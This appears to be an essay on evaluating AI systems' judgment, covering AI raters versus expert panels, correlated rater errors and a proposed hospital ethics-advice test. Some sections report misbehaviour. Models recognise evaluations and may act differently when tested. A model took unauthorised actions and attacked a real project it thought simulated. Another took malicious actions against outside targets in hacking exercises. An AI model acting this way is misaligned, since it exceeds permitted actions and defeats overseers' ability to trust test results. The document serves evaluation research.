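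This doesn't show that the models are generally better than the panels. The researchers chose these cases because the two sides disagreed, so panel errors were probably much more common than usual. Only two of the models had a statistically clear lead. The senior specialists also saw both sides' diagnoses before deciding, and agreement among the models may have swayed them. Still, the result shows how much a score can depend on which doctors wrote the standard.

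The researchers also used the AI jury to help decide which cases most needed expert review. They sent 161 cases to the panels because the models' diagnoses differed sharply from the ward doctors'. The lower the jury scored the models for safety in this comparison, the more likely the panel was to disagree with the ward doctors.

### Giving a rater the experts' standard

The hospital's AI raters needed a new expert diagnosis for every case. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to build a rater that could apply one written standard to new work. They work for Forum AI, which develops such raters.

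Senior experts assessed the same AI answers and explained their reasoning in interviews. The team turned these interviews into written standards, which other experts used to label a set of examples. The team then adjusted the AI rater to match those labels and tested it on held-back examples.

The first version assessed the sources that AI models cite when they answer questions about the news. It sorted each source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagged outlets under state control. For comparison, two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote their own rubrics from a short task description and unlabelled examples. The guided rater agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The guided rater also used Claude Code, so a stronger model can't explain its lead.

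However, the unguided agents had to guess what the experts counted as a bad source, such as any informal website. A newly hired human rater would have had the same trouble. The comparison shows that a rater needs to know the standard, but not whether the long interviews taught the rater more than a page of definitions would have.

Sorting sources also takes less judgment about particular circumstances than advising a family does. When the researchers averaged the source scores within each answer, the guided rater's correlation with the experts was only 0.37. When experts reasonably disagreed, a larger group settled the question, by majority vote if necessary. The rater therefore learned a single answer even where several were defensible, a limitation that Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge.

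An individual expert's judgment may be harder to teach than a shared standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. They first adjusted the model using each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The model was much better at matching scores for technical validity (36%) than for innovativeness (4%).

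The experts may have been unable to put their judgment into words. They also described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. A larger model might have made better use of the descriptions. When the experts re-scored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This sample may have been tiny, since the published percentages would fit as few as eight scores.

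### The same answer every time

AI raters can be much more consistent than that. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 patient summaries written by medical students, five times each. With a rubric but no examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave virtually identical scores every time (kappa 1.00) but matched the experts' scores only 59% of the time. Adding three scored examples with the reasons for each score, and telling the model to think step by step, raised this to 71%. With the same additions, Mistral Large was less consistent (kappa 0.80) but matched the experts 77% of the time.

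A model's agreement with itself over repeated answers can also look like consensus. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated the pathology Delphi study with three models from 2024, using 180 questions about what to expect from AI in pathology by 2030. Each AI "panel" was a single model that answered every question five times without seeing its earlier answers.

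The AI panels agreed on 83% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and its settings. They agreed on at least 33 of the 39 questions on which the 24 human experts had not. At its least random setting, Llama 3 reached agreement on all 180 questions, but its answers differed significantly from the experts' on 46% of them. Pantanowitz and colleagues caution that such agreement shows only that a model is consistent, not that it is right.

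When the researchers made the models' answers more random, fewer of the models' answers differed significantly from the experts'. The researchers took this as a sign that the predictions were more realistic. But with only five answers per question, more randomness also makes a real difference harder to detect.

### Raters that share their mistakes

A panel of different models should do better than one model answering five times, as long as the models make different mistakes. If five AI raters each misjudge 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about 6% of cases. But if all five behave like a single rater in 80% of cases and err independently in the rest, the majority will be wrong in 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 17% of cases, which is only slightly better than one rater's 20%.

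Researchers summarise this as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example ρ is 0.8, so the five raters are worth 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of raters would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small models with three leading ones (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) reports figures for a panel that labelled products for online shops.

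| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt for product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When AI raters share mistakes, their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Kohli had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If the models had been just as accurate but had erred independently, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

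A panel may also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Debate doesn't necessarily help either. In *SLMJury* (2026), no group of debating models did better than its strongest member working alone.

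A panel can still be a better choice than a single model. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual rater even though it had only 2.6 effective votes. A panel may also be safer when nobody has checked the models against trusted answers, because the evaluator can't know which model is best. But the number of effective votes alone doesn't show how accurate a panel is. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

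Some of the mistakes that AI raters appear to share may also be errors in the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an AI rater had confidently contradicted the label. In 82 of them, the median answer of three other models matched the rater's. The models may all be making the same mistake, or some of the labels may be wrong, as the senior doctors' diagnoses suggested for the hospital panels. Experts would have to re-examine the cases to find out.

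### Which safeguards carry over

Training cases, seeded cases and monitoring for drift work for AI raters as well as human ones, because each compares a rater with an outside standard. The scored examples that helped Claude Sonnet 4 were a form of training. Seeded cases are pieces of work with known scores that an examiner mixes in with the rest. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small, trusted set of such cases to measure each AI rater's accuracy and find mistakes that several share. If five raters each misjudge 20% of cases independently, all five will be wrong together in only 0.03% of cases. So if all five misjudge even one seeded case in 100, there is reason to suspect a shared mistake or an error in the known score.

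The main risk with an AI rater is that its scoring will change when the model or its instructions are updated, whereas a human examiner's scoring may drift during a session. An evaluator should therefore rerun the seeded cases after each update, before comparing new scores with old ones.

Adding raters, taking a majority vote and treating unanimity as a sign of confidence all depend on the raters being fairly independent. Human panels can lack this independence too, but AI panels may lack it even when they look diverse. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* reports a clearer benefit from mixing model families, with a correlation of 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them.

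In the ventilator case, five AI raters might all give high marks to advice that mentions both of the man's remarks but doesn't address what he meant by them, and a sixth might well do the same. An ethicist would be more likely to notice the omission, especially if she scored the advice before seeing the AI scores.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of blind expert check as the last stage in choosing an AI rater. The earlier stages screen for missing or constant scores, compare the candidate with other AI raters, and test whether it favours its own model family. The researchers have tried those earlier stages on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, but no dental hygiene expert has yet graded the coach's responses.

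## Designing an evaluation of an AI system's judgment

A hospital could examine an AI system as it would a trainee ethicist, by having a few expert raters score its answers to a set of cases. The AI system is easier to examine in one respect, because it can answer the same case a hundred times without remembering its earlier attempts. If an examiner asks an ethicist about the man on the ventilator twice in one afternoon, the second question mostly tests her memory of her first answer.

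The examiner needs those repeats because a model's advice can vary between runs or change when someone rewords the question. In VALUEPRISM, rephrasing part of a case changed fewer than 9% of answers. This rate is fairly low, but a family that received one of those answers could not tell that different wording would have changed it.

A model's training data may also include published cases and their answers, a problem known as contamination. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 serious software flaws that had become public more recently. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that practical and observational assessments are less vulnerable because they have no standard answers. But if the training data included a discussion of a case like the ventilator case, the model could still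 repeat its best points, and a rater would give it credit for noticing them.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. For the older GPT-5.5, the figure was 27.7% at the very high setting. Apollo had only three days for the work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

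OpenAI also had Astra continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic material probably makes a test harder to recognise, though Apollo's tasks were very different. Astra also took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. The difference was 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so openly stated suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, though unstated suspicion still could.

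Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested, without saying so, in a conversation much like one the daughter might have. The simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined to make major life decisions for the user and suggested turning to friends and a therapist. Neither the user nor the model mentioned grading, but when researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English, the output included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The activity came from an early version of the model, and such translations may be inaccurate.

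Counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognises one. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned, in a passage quoted by Forkast, that the lower figure could mean either less awareness or less visible awareness. Figures from different rounds of testing aren't comparable, since Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 was 43% in one round and 27.7% in another. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from LASR Labs, reports that a prompt that measures recognition well in one model can do little better than chance on another.

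It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to act differently during tests, so the problem is at least possible. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was evaluating mentioned being tested so often.

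People also behave differently when watched, which is why Utah's courtroom observers arrived unannounced. But an observed judge usually tries to look good, so a patient hearing shows that she can be patient, and an examiner can treat it as roughly the upper limit of her usual conduct.

A model's test results don't set an upper or lower limit on how well it will behave outside tests, because recognising a test could make its behaviour better or worse. Anthropic's translations included cases where the model apparently thought its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while describing the project's maintainer as simulated.

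### Hiding who wrote the advice

Knowing that a model wrote the advice can also influence raters. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave it one of his replies as an example of the style.

The researchers then randomly divided 642 online participants into three groups. People who knew who had written each answer preferred the AI's advice 46.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who didn't know. The answers were identical, so the label alone reduced the preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points, from a majority to a minority.

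The third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. This larger gap is harder to interpret because the other groups answered a different question, about which advice was more useful. On four dilemmas, people who had read the advice chose the AI less often than people who hadn't. Appiah had given clear directions on those four, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Raters in a test of ethics consultation might also reward directness, though the profession disagrees about whether consultants should be direct.

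Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found no such effect among five physicians at an Israeli hospital. The physicians first put 25 dilemmas from their own practice to three AI models and rated the answers. They later rated answers to 25 new dilemmas without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them. The median rating for the AI answers was 4 out of 5 both times.

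This is weak evidence that hiding the source makes no difference, because the second stage also used new dilemmas and gave the physicians finished reports, whereas in the first stage they had questioned the models themselves. Either change could have masked an effect of knowing the source.

AI raters may need blinding too. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and found that the model was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude had produced them. The bias is tiny, but removing the label takes almost no effort.

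### A test with 60 cases

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether an AI system's written advice is as good as that of the hospitals' ethicists. The following design is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The evaluator starts with the ventilator case and draws 59 others at random from past consultations. A clinician removes identifying details and rewrites each case as the first message a relative or nurse might send. The evaluator keeps the cases private so developers can't train on them.

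Each message leaves out some facts. The daughter mentions her father's remark about machines, but his remark about wanting every chance appears only on a fact sheet. The adviser, human or AI, can ask up to five questions, which an assistant answers from the sheet. An adviser who never asks what else the father said won't learn about last winter.

Twelve ethicists answer five cases each. The AI system answers every case ten times in its original wording, ten times after a rewording that keeps the facts the same, and ten times after a change to one important fact. In the ventilator case, the change is that the man said he wanted every chance when he had just spent an hour discussing long-term ventilation, instead of before a minor operation. Good advice should stay the same after the rewording and take the new fact into account.

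For each case, six raters see an ethicist's answer next to one from the AI system. The system's answer is chosen at random from the ten it gave to the case's original wording, because choosing the best one would overstate how well the system usually performs. Both answers follow the same layout and were written to the same 300-word limit. The raters don't know who wrote which answer or what happened to the patient.

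The raters are two ethicists who disagree about directive counsel, an intensive care doctor, a nurse, a lawyer who handles guardianship cases, and someone who has made such a decision for a relative. Each rater works alone, chooses the better advice, and gives the reason in a sentence or two. At the end, the raters guess which answers came from the AI system. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the evaluator should check whether their preferences followed their guesses.

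Before anyone sees an answer, the evaluator also writes a short list of clearly unacceptable acts, such as misstating the law, inventing a fact, or advising the team to stop treatment without the consent of the person entitled to decide. An AI rater screens all 1,800 of the system's answers against the list. An ethicist then checks every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. A confirmed violation counts against the system no matter how many comparisons it wins.

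The evaluator repeats the test for each new version of the system, replacing 30 of the cases each time. If a new version improves only on the 30 cases kept from the previous test, those cases may have leaked.

| Choice | Failure it guards against | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of private cases | Testing only dramatic or widely discussed cases | Missing conflicts that nobody referred to an ethicist |
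| Cases written as ordinary messages | Obvious signs of a test | Recognition that the model doesn't mention |
| Some facts available only on request | Rewarding an adviser who never asks | Good questions that the fact sheet can't answer |
| Repeated and reworded cases | Advice that depends on luck or phrasing | Advice that is consistently wrong |
| Raters from several backgrounds | A blind spot common to one profession | Treating one nurse's view as typical of nurses |
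| Hidden source | Prejudice for or against AI | A writing style that reveals the source |
| Hidden outcome | Outcome bias | Clues to the outcome in the case itself |
| Same length limit | A preference for longer answers | A preference for smoother writing |
| Comparison with an ethicist's answer | Differences in how harshly raters score | A weak ethicist who makes the system look good |
| Written reasons | Preferences that nobody can examine | Reasons that raters invent afterwards |
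| List of unacceptable acts | Serious errors that an average would hide | Harmful acts that nobody listed |
| Repeat for each version | Relying on an old version's record | Changes made between tests |

### What 12 hours of rating can show

Six raters who each judge 60 cases make 360 comparisons. At about two minutes each, close to the lawyers' median in the legal experiment, the comparisons take 12 hours in total, or two hours per rater. Two minutes may be too little, since the raters have to read the case as well as the advice. Written reasons could add another 18 hours at three minutes each, and the ethicists' own answers another 30 hours at half an hour each. Preparing the cases and fact sheets might take longer than all the rating and writing combined.

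If all 360 comparisons were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. But six raters who judge the same pair of answers will tend to agree. If we assume their choices have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for effective votes makes the six votes per case count as 2.4. The 360 comparisons then count as 144, and the margin of error grows to about eight points. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because each ethicist writes five of the answers.

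| Result | What the hospitals could conclude |
|---|---|
| The AI system wins 60% of comparisons | These raters probably prefer its advice on cases like these |
| It wins 54% | The raters may have no preference, since the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 62% |
| It wins 60% on the 15 cases about patients who cannot communicate | Very little, because the margin for 15 cases is about 16 points |
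| It wins 52%, and its next version wins 57% | The new version may be no better |
| Checkers find no unacceptable act in any of the 60 cases | Up to about 5% of similar cases could still lead to one |

Asking for 30 answers to each of the 60 cases would hardly change the last conclusion. The repeated answers would help evaluators find errors that the system makes only occasionally on those cases, but not errors that arise only in other kinds of case.

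Six raters also can't show whether a particular case is contested. If experts in general were evenly split on which answer was better, six of them would still divide 5 to 1 or agree unanimously 22% of the time.

With 120 cases and three raters for each, the comparisons would still take 12 hours, and the margin would fall from about eight points to 6.5. But the hospitals would have to prepare twice as many cases, and each case would get fewer points of view. This is probably worthwhile for an overall comparison, but six raters per case are better if the hospitals also want to learn what people from different backgrounds disagree about.

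### Whether approval measures good advice

Even a clear win might show only that the AI system writes more persuasively than the ethicists. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the substance of GPT-4's advice from its smooth writing.

The physicians' ratings give more reason to worry, because they missed a serious fault that anyone could have found by looking up the references. Ben Shitrit and colleagues checked the cited sources and found that 65% of those from OpenAI's o1 didn't exist, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers. Another model, OpenEvidence, invented no sources, but the physicians didn't rate it higher for that. A physician can be right to like an answer whose citations are wrong, and the researchers didn't measure whether the advice was medically correct.

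The design reduces this problem by having someone separately check for invented facts. The evaluator could also have an editor rewrite both answers in the same plain style, though the editor might improve a weak argument or drop a careful qualification. Neither step would catch advice that is well written and factually correct but subtly unwise. Training the system on these raters' choices could also teach it to flatter them, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

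A critic might therefore stop scoring judgment and rely on a published list of prohibited acts. Patients and courts could read the list and object to it, and a persuasive answer would earn no extra credit. Training a model to pass would also do less harm, since the list is meant to make the model avoid those acts.

Some evidence suggests that explicit prohibitions work. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions didn't say whether using the internet was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its actions, so the rates may differ in real use.

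Good prohibitions are harder to write for ethical advice. A rule against recommending that treatment stop might protect the 71-year-old man from a hasty decision, but it would also prevent the system from supporting Mr. French, who wants the machine removed. A narrower rule could forbid such a recommendation until someone has established the patient's wishes. But in the ventilator case, someone would still have to judge what the patient's two remarks establish about his wishes.

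A list is the safer choice for acts that are wrong in almost every case, especially when the harm is irreversible. Hospitals that don't trust expert approval for other acts could limit the AI system, for example, to explaining the law and suggesting questions about the father's earlier statements, while an ethicist decides what to recommend to the daughter.
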